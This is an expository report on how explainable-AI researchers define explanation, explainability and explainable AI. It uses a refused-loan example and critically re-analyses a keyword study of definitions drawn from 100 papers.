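# How researchers define explanation, explainability and explainable AI

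## What the three terms name

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research on making AI systems understandable to the people who build them, use them or are affected by their decisions. The need arises mostly with machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Such a program can be accurate even when no one, including its makers, can say why it gave a particular answer. Researchers in the field use three related terms: explanation, explainability and explainable AI. They often define these terms in similar words, although the terms name different kinds of thing.

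*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) gives a simple version of a common example in this literature, a refused loan. A bank's machine-learning model takes each applicant's age, yearly income and current account balance as inputs. A 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $4,000 applies, and the model rejects her application. The bank tells her that her balance is too low and suggests that she raise it to $14,000 before she applies again.

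The explanation is what the bank tells her. Explainability is the capacity of the bank's model and software to give an applicant an understandable account of a refusal. Explainable AI is the field that supplies the methods, including the one the bank used to arrive at $14,000.

### An act, a capacity and a field

"Explanation", like "translation", can name something a person does or the thing that results. Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021), in *XAI Handbook*, collected six dictionary and encyclopedia entries, including Merriam-Webster's "act of making plain or understandable" and Oxford's "a statement or account". *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a long review of what philosophers and psychologists know about explaining, divides the act into two processes. In the cognitive process, someone works out the causes of an event and selects a few of them. In the social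 process, that person passes that explanation to someone else. At the bank, the search for a change that would reverse the refusal corresponds to the cognitive process. The exchange with the applicant, including any questions she asks, is the social process, and the letter is the result.

The ending of "explainability", like that of "solubility", suggests a property, and most authors treat it as something a system has. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, a framework for describing how explanations come about, defines it as a "capacity to construct and communicate an account" that makes an outcome understandable. A system can have this capacity without using it, so the bank's system is explainable even on a day when nobody asks about a refusal. Conversely, a clerk could write a plausible letter about a system that nobody can explain. The applicant would then have something that looks like an explanation,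 but the system would still lack explainability. A few authors instead treat explainability as a quantity. *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2019) equates it with "the extent of explanation", so one model can have more of it than another.

"Explainable AI" can mean a research field, as in "she works in explainable AI", or a system, as in "the bank bought an explainable AI". The abbreviation XAI usually stands for the field, but authors use it for both.

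Some of the differences between definitions of the three terms may arise only because the terms name different kinds of things. A definition of an explanation would naturally describe what the explanation contains, while a definition of a research field would naturally state the field's aims. Similarly, a definition of "diagnosis" will probably mention a disease and its signs, and a definition of "diagnostic medicine" will probably mention patients and the specialty's purpose, but that difference wouldn't mean that doctors disagree about diagnosis.

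Not every author keeps the three kinds apart. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of the field by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), starts from the Cambridge dictionary's definition of "explanation" as the details or reasons that someone gives to make something clear. It replaces "someone" with a model, adds an audience, and defines explainability as the "details and reasons a model gives" to make its functioning clear. It then defines explainable AI as an AI that "produces details or reasons" to the same end. Taken literally, the first definition makes the applicant's letter the explainability of the bank's system, when the letter is a product of that explainability. The near-identical wording of the two definitions obscures the fact that they define different kinds of thing.

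### The working vocabulary

Philosophers of science supplied two Latin terms that XAI researchers still use. The explanandum is the thing to be explained, here the refusal. The explanans is the information that explains it, here the balance of $4,000 and the claim that $14,000 would have been enough. The explainee is the person who receives the explanation, and the explainer is whoever or whatever gives it. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) reduces explaining in its simplest form to an explainer, an explanandum and an explainee, and adds that the explanandum may be a whole system or one aspect of it. The applicant wants to know about a single refusal, but an auditor might want to know how the model treats all applicants under 35. That is a different explanandum, and the applicant's letter would be of little use to the auditor.

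A black box is a system whose inner workings its users cannot see or cannot understand. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) says a model may be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because it is proprietary and kept secret by its owner. The bank's model could be a black box for either reason. Even a very short scoring formula is a black box to an applicant if the company that sold it will not show it to her.

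Interpretability is easiest to see in a model that lacks both obstacles. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe the linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose that the bank used one, ignored age, and counted income and balance in thousands of dollars:

score = 0.4 × income + 1 × balance, with a loan for any score of 34 or more.

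The applicant's score is 0.4 × 50 + 4 = 24, which is 10 points below the threshold. Each extra thousand dollars in the account adds one point, so she would reach the threshold with a balance of $14,000. She would also reach it with an income of $75,000 and her current balance. Anyone who has the formula can work this out, so no further method is needed to explain the refusal. But Mumuni and Mumuni warn that the weights become hard to interpret when inputs are correlated, as income and savings tend to be.

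If the model is a black box, the bank needs a post-hoc explanation, which is produced after the output, usually by a separate method. In one such method, the bank changes the applicant's figures and reruns the model until the output flips. The result is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how the facts would have had to differ for the outcome to be different. *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) applies this approach to credit decisions and notes that the model remains a black box. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives the example of an applicant whose income was £30,000 and who would have received the loan at £45,000. It also argues that several such statements may help more than the single closest one. In the formula above, the applicant might well prefer to know about both the balance and the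 income.

Another post-hoc method is to build a second, simpler model that imitates the first, and to use it to explain the first model's predictions. Such an explanation may lack faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the system did. In Rudin's example from criminal justice, a model uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Because race correlates with both in the data, an imitation could match most of the predictions with a rule about race, but that rule would misdescribe how the original model made them. A bank could make the same mistake by telling an applicant that her postcode counted against her when the model had used only her income.

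A counterfactual can be correct and still mislead. In an example from Günther and colleagues, the applicant plans to save $5,000 a year for two years. She assumes that the advice will still hold when she is 34, and that a balance above $14,000 would work as well as exactly $14,000. Neither follows from the letter. The researchers also describe a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, in which working more hours than the counterfactual called for made the outcome unfavourable again.

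A justification is a reason why an output is good, and it need not describe how the model produced that output. "People with small savings default more often" may justify refusing a loan, even if the model gave no weight to savings. Miller also distinguishes justification from explanation. The two are easily confused in ordinary speech, because a customer who asks a bank to explain its decision would often accept either.

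Interpretability and explainability cause the most trouble, because many authors use them interchangeably. Miller equates them. Mumuni and Mumuni describe a difference but choose to use the terms loosely, which they say is common practice. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call interchangeable use a misuse. They define interpretability as passive, the level at which a model makes sense to an observer, and explainability as active, something the model does to clarify its workings. Zhong finds three positions in the literature. Some authors hold that a model must be interpretable before it can be explainable, others hold that explainable models are interpretable by default but interpretable models are not explainable by default, and others draw no distinction. A useful but far from universal convention reserves "interpretable" for models that a person can follow directly, like the formula above.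 Under this convention, a random forest with a good method for writing letters would be explainable but not interpretable.

### Five questions to put to a definition

Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, who counted keywords in definitions from 100 papers, sorted those words under five facets. Each facet is a question that a definition may or may not answer:

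- **Where** is the explanation needed? At the bank, in a credit decision by a model.
- **Why** is it needed? So that the applicant can understand the refusal, contest it or do better next time.
- **Whom** is it for? The applicant.
- **What** does it contain? Her balance, and the balance that would have sufficed.
- **How** does it act on the person who receives it? It describes, presents or reveals something.

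Saeed and Omlin (2021) addressed the same questions in *Explainable AI (XAI)*. They wrote that explainability "provides insights to a targeted audience to fulfill a need", and identified the insights, the audience and the need as its three components. These correspond to the questions of what, to whom and why.

Palacio and colleagues quote a 2018 paper by Montavon and colleagues that defines an explanation as a "collection of features of the interpretable domain" that contributed, for a given example, to a decision. A feature is one of the model's inputs, such as income, and the interpretable domain is a form of the data that people can understand. Leue and colleagues define explainability as a system's ability to give information that "helps a human understand" it. For explainable AI (XAI), Barredo Arrieta and colleagues quote D. Gunning, who wrote that XAI will create machine-learning techniques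 that enable human users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the coming generation of AI partners.

| Facet | Explanation | Explainability | Explainable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | a decision on a given example | a system | machine learning, AI partners |
| Why | – | understanding | understanding, trust, management |
| Whom | – | a human | human users |
| What | the features that contributed | information | – |
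| How | – | provides, helps | enables |

The sorting takes some judgement. Another reader could file "helps" under why, or think the word "interpretable" implies a human audience. The cell under explainable AI is empty, even though Gunning mentions techniques, because that facet covers what an explanation contains, and techniques are what the field produces. The word "ability" is not in the table because it answers none of the five questions. It states what kind of thing explainability is, and a reader has to go back to the grammar to see that.

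The first and last columns also show the widest contrast between definitions in this literature. Montavon and colleagues list content, while Gunning states goals. The difference is like that between "the features that influenced the output" and "so that users can trust the system". The bank can satisfy the first by naming the account balance, provided the balance influenced the output, even if the applicant doesn't understand the explanation. To know whether it has satisfied the second, the bank has to check whether the explanation enables the applicant to trust the system.

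Some rules on refused credit define an explanation by its content, others by its goal. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, a set of sample notices, includes a checklist with entries such as "Length of employment" and "Limited credit experience". The lender must give factors that it actually used, but need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "Length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. This is close to a pure content rule. The EU's Court of Justice put more weight on the goal in the case of a customer in Austria whom a mobile phone operator had turned away after an automated credit check. According to the court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.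 Handing over only the algorithm fails that test, even though it would leave out very little content.

Defining an explanation by its goal raises another problem, because a false explanation can sometimes achieve that goal. If the aim is trust, a confident letter with an invented reason may work better than an accurate one. If the bank's model penalised certain postcodes, an accurate letter ought to reduce the applicant's trust. Miller similarly notes that an explainer who wants to generate trust may do better with a less likely but more convincing explanation, while the explainee wants to understand the decision. Some definitions address this problem by requiring both content and a goal. Palacio and colleagues define an explanation as a process of describing facts that also makes it easier for a person to understand matters related to those facts. An invented reason does not meet this definition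 because it describes no fact, and the raw algorithm does not meet it if the applicant cannot understand it.

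## What a keyword study of 100 papers found

Gunning's definition of explainable AI mentions trust and Montavon and colleagues' definition of an explanation doesn't, but two definitions are too few to establish a general pattern. Zhang and colleagues extracted the definitions from 100 papers and counted the words in them. They concluded that researchers define explanation mainly by its content, that definitions of explainable AI are broader and say more about goals, and that explainability bridges the two. Their counts support the first claim well, the second somewhat, and the third very little.

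### How the researchers collected the definitions

The word count is part of a larger survey of interactive information systems, which Zhang and colleagues posted in July 2025. The survey also covers how designers present explanations on a screen and how researchers measure their quality. The systems include search engines, chatbots and recommender systems, which suggest films, products or songs. Zhang and colleagues deliberately included older systems without modern AI, such as search engines with classic ranking models and software that warns people about phishing.

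The researchers searched eight sources: IEEE Xplore and the ACM's full-text collection (computing and engineering), PsycInfo (psychology), Google Scholar, Web of Science, ScienceDirect, Wiley Online Library and the journal MIS Quarterly, which they reached through Google Scholar. They set no earliest publication year and followed PRISMA, a standard procedure for systematic reviews. The main search, in September 2023, returned 1,391 papers. A second search in January 2024, with additional terms such as "interpretability" and "generative AI", returned another 100.

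A paper qualified only if it was a full, peer-reviewed paper in English that reported a study with real users. It also had to provide insight about what users need from explanations or how they perceive them, and about how designers build explainability into a system. These rules excluded, for example, a paper on fitting explanations to what a user already knows, because the method had been tested only on existing data, and a paper on explainable robots that offered perspectives but no experiment. One hundred papers remained. Seventeen of them reported more than one user study, which brought the total to 121 studies. Most of the studies were small, with fewer than 100 participants in 81 of them and three in the smallest. The small samples matter little for the definitions, because a paper can define a term carefully however few participants its study had.

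The researchers copied the definitions into a spreadsheet and found that they fell into three groups, for explanation, explainability and XAI. They analysed the text of each group with a Python program and sorted the keywords under the five facets of where, why, whom, what and how. Three of the researchers each extracted the data from a third of the papers, checked one another's work and settled disagreements by discussion. They don't report how often they disagreed, or how they handled words that could fit more than one facet.

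The five facets are general questions that Zhang and colleagues brought to the definitions, so they overstate their finding when they later describe the facets as dimensions that researchers "have used to conceptualize explainability". The same questions would sort the words in definitions of "umbrella" (outdoors, to stay dry, for people, a canopy on a stick, by keeping the rain off). It is therefore unsurprising that every facet contains some words, and how the words divide among the facets is more informative.

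### What they counted

The table below gives the most frequent keywords in each group of definitions, with the number of times each occurs. It leaves out words that occur only twice, except where a cell would otherwise be empty. "ML" stands for machine learning, and "-based" covers compounds such as "example-based".

| Facet | Explanation | Explainability | Explainable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where (context) | decision 10, model 7, system 4 | model 9, system 9, decision 6, AI 5, ML 3 | AI 45, system 21, decision 13, model 13, black box 4, ML 4 |
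| Why (goal) | understand 7, help 5 | understand 9, ability 7, interpretable 3 | understand 15, transparency 8, interpretable 5, trust 4, help 3 |
| Whom (audience) | user 7, human 3 | human 9, user 8 | user 13, human 8 |
| What (content) | recommendation 10, reason 6, feature 5, item 4, information 3, insight 3, justification 3 | information 7, item 4, recommendation 4, output 3, prediction 3, specific 3, -based 3 | recommendation 6, specific 4, inner workings 3, prediction 3, result 3, technology 3 |
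| How (action) | describe 3, present 3 | present 2 | reveal 2 |

Zhang and colleagues drew three conclusions from these lists. They call explanation "content-centric", citing words such as "justification", "alternative", "behavior", "causality" and "classification". They find that definitions of XAI cover more of the context and more goals, including transparency and trust, and refer explicitly to black boxes and inner workings. They also conclude that explainability connects the two. It shares "feature", "item" and "information" with explanation, and "AI", "ML" and "interpretable" with XAI. "Help" is the only word that explanation and XAI share with each other but not with explainability.

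The definitions of the three terms also share most of their vocabulary. Nine words appear in all three lists: "system", "decision", "model", "understand", "user", "human", "recommendation", "reason" and "specific". Together they account for more than half of the occurrences in each list (56 of 95 for explanation, 59 of 109 for explainability and 95 of 188 for XAI).

The researchers also found that most definitions place explainability in the model or the system, and that few mention the training data. A definition's goal also implies a relationship between people and machines. If the goal is trust, an explanation should lead people to rely on the system, whereas if the goal is comprehension, it should leave them able to control it. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future definitions specify the intended relationship. They also complain that words like "user" and "human" are too generic.

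### The counts as shares

Raw counts are higher for XAI in almost everything because its keyword list is about twice as long as the list for explanation. For example, "understand" occurs 15 times in definitions of XAI and only 7 times in definitions of explanation, but it makes up 8% of the XAI list and 7% of the explanation list. A fair comparison needs percentages, which Zhang and colleagues' survey doesn't give. The percentages in the next table were calculated for this report by adding up all the listed keywords under each facet, including those that occur twice, and dividing by the total for the term. The last two columns repeat the calculation without the word "AI", which doesn't appear in the explanation list.

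| Facet | Explanation (95 occurrences) | Explainability (109) | XAI (188) | Explainability without "AI" (104) | XAI without "AI" (143) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where (context) | 22% | 29% | 53% | 26% | 38% |
| Why (goal) | 13% | 21% | 21% | 22% | 27% |
| Whom (audience) | 11% | 16% | 11% | 16% | 15% |
| What (content) | 48% | 32% | 14% | 34% | 18% |
| How (action) | 6% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 1% |

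The three terms differ most in content words, which make up 46 of 95 occurrences for explanation, 35 of 109 for explainability and 26 of 188 for XAI. Explanation's share is more than three times XAI's, and still well over twice as large when "AI" is excluded. This is the firmest result in the study, but it doesn't mean that researchers agree on what the content should be. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for firmer foundations in the field, reports that they still had no consensus in July 2026 on what counts as an explanation.

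Context words account for 100 of the 188 keyword occurrences in definitions of XAI, but 45 of those 100 are the word "AI". Because "AI" is part of the term being defined, its frequency is weak evidence that researchers emphasize context. Without it, context words still have the largest share, but that share falls from 53% to 38%.

The claim that XAI is the goal-related term is less secure. Goal words have a 21% share in definitions of both XAI and explainability, compared with 13% in definitions of explanation. XAI has a higher share than explainability only when "AI" is removed, at 27% to 22%. Goals aren't the largest facet for any of the three terms. It would be more accurate to say that researchers define XAI first by its setting and then by its aims.

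Explainability falls between explanation and XAI on content and context, as a bridge between the two would. On goals it is level with XAI or somewhat below it, and it has the highest share of words for the audience. But its combined word counts could fall between those of the other two terms even if no single author had joined content to goals. This would happen if half of all authors used "explainability" to mean an explanation and the other half used it to mean the research field.

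Some of the definitions in the survey's appendix suggest that this happens. One in the explainability group begins with "Explainability or Explainable AI (XAI)" and defines both at once, as everything that makes AI more understandable to people. Another describes explainability as a research area. In the XAI group, one definition is of "explainability in AI (XAI)". Other definitions do combine facets, such as "the ability of a model to make its functioning clearer to an audience", which includes a content, a goal and an audience. To find out how common such definitions are, someone would have to read each definition and note which facets it covers, because a word count across the whole group can't show this.

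Zhang and colleagues also don't report how many definitions each group contains, which limits every comparison. The 45 occurrences of "AI" might come from 45 definitions that use the word once, or from 15 that use it three times. Without the number of definitions, readers can't work out what proportion of authors mention trust, or test whether a difference between two terms could be due to chance. The problem is worst for rare words. Of the five words the researchers cite to illustrate what definitions of explanation emphasize, "justification" occurs three times and the others twice each, so one or two papers could account for any of them.

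### What the counted words meant

Counting words with a program does not account for what they mean in a sentence. Zhang and colleagues print an example sentence beside each keyword in their appendix, and these examples show that the word was often not used in the sense its facet implies.

The study classes "information" as a content word, but at least two of its three occurrences in the explanation group describe whoever or whatever does the explaining, not what an explanation contains. In the example for explanation, an "information provider" usually initiates explanations, and another sentence in the group refers to an "intelligent information system". In the explainability group, one sentence about medical searches contributes "health information" and "misleading information", both referring to search results. Other sentences do use the word for content, including one that calls for enough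 information to reconstruct why a system made a prediction.

"Present" is supposed to describe how an explanation acts on the person who receives it. The examples for explanation contain three uses of the word, which matches the count, but only one describes something an explanation does, which is to present the probabilities of answers. Another is an adjective, in a sentence about which features "are present" in an image. In the third, a confused user presents the behaviour they had expected from the system. The examples for explainability contain two uses, which also matches the count. In both, the system presents a search result or a recommendation, which is the explanandum, the thing to be explained. If the program counted these uses, explainability has no words that belong under "how".

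The example for "causality" says that explanations aim at a high level of "causability", which is a different concept, and doesn't contain the word "causality". *How well can a large language model explain business processes* (2024) collects earlier definitions of both. In these, causality is a requirement that a method preserve the causal relationships between a model's inputs and outputs, and causability is the measurable extent to which an explanation gives someone a specified level of causal understanding. Causability belongs under "why" because it concerns an explanation's effect on a person, whereas causality concerns what the explanation contains.

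Researchers measure causability with the System Causability Scale, a questionnaire from *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2019). People rate how much they agree with ten statements. Only a few of these mention causes, such as "I found the explanations helped me to understand causality". Others are about whether the explanations arrived in good time or whether the person needed support to understand them.

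That leaves one sentence about explanation that uses "causality" in its ordinary sense. The XAI group also has one, about models that try to provide the "reason and causality behind their decisions". The word isn't in the XAI list because the lists contain only words that occur at least twice. With one such sentence in each group, explanation and XAI do not differ in how often causality comes up.

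A few other examples are just as odd. The researchers filed "technology" as a content word for XAI, but their example is a sentence about explaining decisions in "non-technical terms". They counted "accuracy" as a goal of XAI, but in the example it is a constraint, because developers are meant to preserve a model's accuracy while they add explanations. The method also ignores negation. According to one sentence, a justification can show why a decision is good "without necessarily describing the algorithmic details", and a program that looks for forms of "describe" would find one there.

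These mistakes hardly affect the finding about content. Without "information" and "causality" in the explanation list, content words still make up 41 of the remaining 90 occurrences, or 46%.

The treatment of "ability" has larger consequences, because the researchers filed it under "why", where it accounts for seven of the 23 goal words in definitions of explainability. In the examples, however, the word refers to a capacity rather than a goal, such as a system's ability to explain its recommendations, a model's ability to make its functioning clearer, or humans' ability to understand an explanation. The same usage is common in older surveys. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, for instance, define comprehensibility as a learning algorithm's ability to represent what it has learned in a form that humans can understand.

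Removing "ability" lowers explainability's goal share from 21% to 16%, and removing "AI" as well leaves it at 16%. This is close to explanation's 13% and well below XAI's 27% without "AI". The correction supports the claim that definitions of XAI are the most concerned with goals, which the original table left in doubt. It does not support the idea that explainability is a bridge between explanation and XAI, because explainability is now closer to explanation than to XAI on this facet.

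"Ability" is also the most frequent word that appears only in the explainability list. Describing explainability as a mixture of explanation and explainable AI therefore leaves out its most distinctive word, which refers to a capacity and does not properly belong among the facets.

The researchers present trust as one of the goals characteristic of XAI, but it also appears in a definition they quote for explainability, as a requirement to promote "reliability and trust in the AI output". Another explainability definition includes making models "transparent". Neither "trust" nor "transparency" reached the explainability list, presumably because each occurred only once. "Trust" occurs only four times in the XAI list, so the difference is between about 2% of the words for XAI and 1% for explainability.

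Synonyms create a similar false contrast. "Inner workings" appears only in the XAI list, but the explainability list has "internal", from a definition about the "internal mechanics" of algorithms, and the appendix adds "functioning". The contrast disappears in the survey's closing discussion, where Zhang and colleagues write that existing research commonly defines explainability through transparency, trust and comprehensibility. Two of those three words come from their XAI list.

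The same kind of check rules out most of the evidence for the bridge. On the explanation side, "information" has mixed meanings, and the explainability example of "feature" comes from a list of methods that includes feature importance. On the XAI side, "AI" and "ML" only name the technology. The XAI example of "interpretable" is about interpretable machine learning as a subfield, while the explainability example defines interpretability, which is a different term. The only word left is "item", which probably appears because of how the researchers searched for papers.

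### Which papers the search could find

Every query Zhang and colleagues list contains the words "user" and "explainability". In ten of the queries, the only other topics are "search" and "recommendation", while most of the later ones also allow "AI" or "conversational agent". According to the survey's text, the second search replaced "explainability" with "interpretability" and "scrutability". None of the listed queries contains "explanation" or "XAI", although these are two of the three terms the researchers later compared.

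Selecting papers by keyword tends to make those keywords more common in the results. A paper that mentions users in its abstract is more likely than others to mention them in its definitions, and so is a paper that reports a user study, which the survey required. The frequency of "user" therefore doesn't show that researchers on explainable AI usually have an audience in mind. Papers that develop new algorithms and test them without participants might mention users much less often, but the survey excluded them.

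"Recommendation" and "item" are a more serious problem, because they supply 14 of explanation's 46 content words. In a typical sentence from the appendix, explanations try to show "how a recommended item relates to a user preferences". An author who studied loans would have written about decisions instead. The researchers filed "decision" under where (context) and "recommendation" under what (content), although a user may want either explained. Two sentences that define explanation in the same way could therefore be counted differently. "An explanation tells the applicant why the bank made its decision" would count towards context, while "An explanation tells the viewer why the site made its recommendation" would count towards content.

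So the finding about content may be an accident of studying recommender systems. To check, one can remove "recommendation", "item" and "AI" from all three lists. Content words then make up 32 of 81 occurrences for explanation (40%), 27 of 96 for explainability (28%) and 20 of 137 for XAI (15%). The order is unchanged, and explanation's share is still more than two and a half times XAI's. If the doubtful "information" and "causality" are also removed, but only from the explanation list, explanation still has 36%. The gap between explanation and explainability is now much smaller, though, and there are too few words to conclude much from it.

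All the definitions of explanation come from papers that the researchers found by searching for "explainability" or one of its near-synonyms. The search therefore missed papers that discuss only explanations and have no reason to distinguish the two terms. Authors who use both terms in the same paper do have a reason, and may distinguish them by giving one a content and the other a purpose. The sample may therefore exaggerate the contrast between the terms, but finding out by how much would require a sample collected in another way.

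Zhang and colleagues note that their search ended in February 2024, so they may have missed recent work on systems built on large language models. Their result is best read as describing how researchers who ran user studies, many of them on search and recommendation, defined the three terms up to early 2024.

### Why "AI" is missing from definitions of explanation

Zhang and colleagues noticed that "AI", the most frequent word in their XAI list, is absent from their list for explanation. They suggest that the idea of explanation may predate AI, with a long history in various fields, and need not be restricted to it. The word list is poor evidence for that history, but they are right about it, since philosophers wrote about explanation long before anyone built a computer.

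One reason is that the term "explainable AI" contains the word "AI", so a definition of it can hardly avoid mentioning AI. A definition of "explanation" in a paper about AI can leave the word out because the reader already knows what the paper is about. Similarly, a car manual may define a brake as a device that slows the vehicle, without using the word "car". The definition is still of a car brake, and its wording isn't evidence of whether brakes are older than cars.

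The examples in the appendix support this. Several definitions of explanation are plainly about AI, or something close to it, but don't contain the letters "AI". One mentions the reasoning process of an "intelligent information system". Another concerns a user who is confused by the activity of an "agent" (a program that acts on its own). A third concerns why a model predicted that a piece of code was vulnerable to attack. A fourth mentions "an ML classifier", a machine-learning program that sorts cases into categories. "ML" is also missing from the explanation list, apparently because it didn't occur often enough.

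Another reason is that the survey deliberately included systems without modern AI. A paper that tested phishing warnings had no reason to mention AI in its definition of an explanation. The absence of the word would then reflect the kind of software the papers studied in recent years, and would not show how old the concept is.

Finally, the researchers pooled definitions from different years into a single count. Even a perfect count of this kind could not show which idea came first, because that would require dated definitions from before AI existed. A search for papers on explainability and users was unlikely to find any.

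### What the measurements can and cannot add

Zhang and colleagues also counted what the user studies measured, which seems to show whether anyone checked that explanations achieve the goals named in definitions. They found 126 measurements and sorted them into six categories. The largest, with 29, covers users' experience, such as whether they found an explanation useful or satisfying. Usability has 26, including ten measurements of whether an explanation was understandable. Another 23 concern properties of the explanation itself, such as its accuracy, and 21 concern its format and presentation. Fourteen fall under ethics, including seven for transparency and four for trust. The remaining 13 record what users did with an explanation, such as how often they clicked on it or how long they looked at it.

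The survey concentrated on measures of the explanations themselves and left out most measures of their effects on people's perceptions, decisions and performance, which its researchers list as a limitation. Comparing these figures with the definitions therefore can't establish that researchers promise trust and then rarely test for it. A study that measured whether explanations made people rely on a system more wisely could have been among the 100 papers without that result appearing in the tables.

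The four measurements of trust also concern a different kind of trust from the one in most definitions of XAI. They measure whether users found the explanation trustworthy, which the researchers distinguish from the more common question of whether an explanation increases trust in the system. A loan applicant who learns that the bank's model penalised her postcode may trust the explanation without trusting the model. "Understandable" is similarly ambiguous. A participant who agrees that an explanation is easy to understand is rating the explanation, and may still be wrong about how the system works.

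Evidence on the effects of explanations is hard to interpret. The University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *Article by Prof. Peters in the journal Information Systems Frontiers* describes a review of 107 experimental user studies. The review starts from the premise that research has not made clear how explanations affect users' perceptions and how those perceptions affect real-world outcomes. For example, an explanation might improve someone's opinion of a system without improving the decisions they make with it.

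Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers choose tests that fit their definitions. If a study defines explainability as a way to foster trust, it should use an established trust questionnaire and record whether people accept or reject the system's recommendations. If the goal is to understand how the system reasons, participants could think aloud while they use it, so that researchers can compare the participants' understanding of the system with how it works. Zhang and colleagues say that definitions and evaluations are currently disconnected. They may be right, but their tables count definitions and measurements separately, so a reader can't tell whether the researchers who named a goal also tested it.

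## What other studies of usage show

No other study appears to have compared definitions of explanation, explainability and explainable AI with one another, so the pattern Zhang and colleagues reported has not been replicated. The closest studies examine how several research communities use one family of words, or compare explainability with near-synonyms such as interpretability. Their results suggest that the meaning of these words depends heavily on the author's field, and that researchers have never agreed on how explainability and interpretability differ.

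### One family of words in four communities

In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) searched conference proceedings from 2007 to 2016 for words about explaining. The conferences covered machine learning (NIPS, now called NeurIPS), language processing (ACL), computer vision (ICCV and ECCV) and cognitive science (the annual conference of the Cognitive Science Society). The abstract says they analysed paper titles, but the body says they analysed proceedings. The body must be right, because they also collected the words within 20 words of each hit, and few titles are that long.

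The researchers searched for strings of letters such as "explain" and "explanation". After adjusting for the size of each conference, they found these strings far more often in cognitive science than in the other three fields. Searches for "interpret" and "compreh" gave a similar result.

The words used near mentions of explaining also differed by field. In cognitive science they included "participant", "task" and "effect", while in the other fields they included "model" and words for the data each field uses. Language researchers tended to use "features", "examples" and "words", and machine-learning researchers "methods", "algorithms" and "results". Computer vision fell between these two. Doran and colleagues took this to mean that language researchers explain a decision by pointing to examples and features, whereas machine-learning researchers want to explain how a system turns inputs into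 outputs.

The contrast with cognitive science is probably real, but it partly reflects a difference in what people are explaining. A psychologist may write that a model explains how participants performed a task, using the model to explain human behaviour. In explainable AI, the model is usually what researchers are trying to explain.

The differences among the other three fields are harder to interpret. Papers on computer vision often mention images, so "images" would probably also appear near "show" or "compare". Doran and colleagues kept only words that were much more frequent than average, but published them as word clouds without counts, so readers can't check how large the differences were. The search also can't separate the three terms, because "explainable" and "explainability" both begin with "explain".

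Doran and colleagues noticed that authors sometimes use these words to ask how a system works and sometimes how one particular input led to an output. From this, they defined three kinds of system. An opaque system doesn't show the user how it gets from inputs to outputs, so a bank's opaque model would return only the refusal. An interpretable system, such as the bank's scoring formula, lets the user study and understand the mathematics. A comprehensible system produces symbols, usually words or pictures, along with its output, and the user has to work out how they are related. It might return the refusal with the words "balance" and "low", even if its inner workings are hidden.

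They then argued for a fourth kind, the truly explainable system, which would do the reasoning itself, combining the symbols with stored knowledge about the subject to produce a finished explanation. They wanted this because two people with different background knowledge may build different explanations from the same symbols. By this standard, interpretable and comprehensible systems make explanations possible but don't provide any. The fourth kind doesn't come from the word search, and the first three go well beyond what the search found. The typology is a proposal for how to use the words, and the search provides little evidence that anyone was using them that way.

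### Explainability and its neighbours

Two years later, Clinciu and Hastie (2019) collected definitions of transparency, intelligibility, interpretability and explainability in *A Survey of Explainable AI Terminology*. They first searched for papers by relevance and keywords, then chose by hand those that defined or compared the terms. They quoted these papers alongside entries from the Cambridge, Oxford and Longman dictionaries, and did not count anything.

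They concluded that most uses of "explainability" mean a way to improve the user's understanding, which defines the term by its goal. Their quotations only weakly support this. All five entries in their table of notions of explainability contain "interpretable" or "interpretability". Only one, Miller's statement that he equates the two terms, contains "explainability". The table for interpretability includes a sentence about how to evaluate an explanation. If two specialists who set out to separate the terms had to fill the explainability table with definitions of interpretability, other authors at the time probably weren't separating them.

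Clinciu and Hastie nevertheless recommended that researchers stop using the terms interchangeably, because a person can interpret a transparent model that offers no explanations. In their diagram, transparency is the broadest concept and contains the other three.

Other reviews use different umbrella terms. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) uses explainability. In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, a review of language processing, Calderon and Reichart (2024) use interpretability. They also note that much of the language-processing literature uses the two words interchangeably, while many papers in the XAI literature distinguish them.

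Authors who do distinguish the two words can disagree about which is which. Zhong describes a line of work in which interpretation is about how a model operates and explanation is about why it produced a particular result. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of AI-assisted decision making, reverses this, with interpretability answering "why?" and explainability answering "how?". The sentence "this model is explainable but not interpretable" would therefore have opposite meanings under the two definitions.

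Some fields have responded by writing their own definitions. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) define seven terms for people who use AI to analyse images of tissue. They consider a system explainable if it provides faithful and appropriate evidence alongside its output, such as a heat map of the regions that led it to grade a tumour as aggressive. They consider it interpretable if a pathologist can understand its reasoning without such added evidence. They say that research, regulatory and clinical communities use the terms inconsistently, and that this causes delays. Their definition of explainability emphasises the content of an explanation, unlike the definition that Clinciu and Hastie thought most common.

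A review of definitions in education, *Systematic Literature Review* (2025), comes closest to the idea that explainability connects explanations to the aims of the field. It calls explainability the way that XAI achieves its goals, and cites a definition of explainability as the ability to explain a model's whole process from input to output. This is consistent with the keyword study, but the review doesn't measure how many authors describe the relationship this way.

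### What practitioners and researchers say

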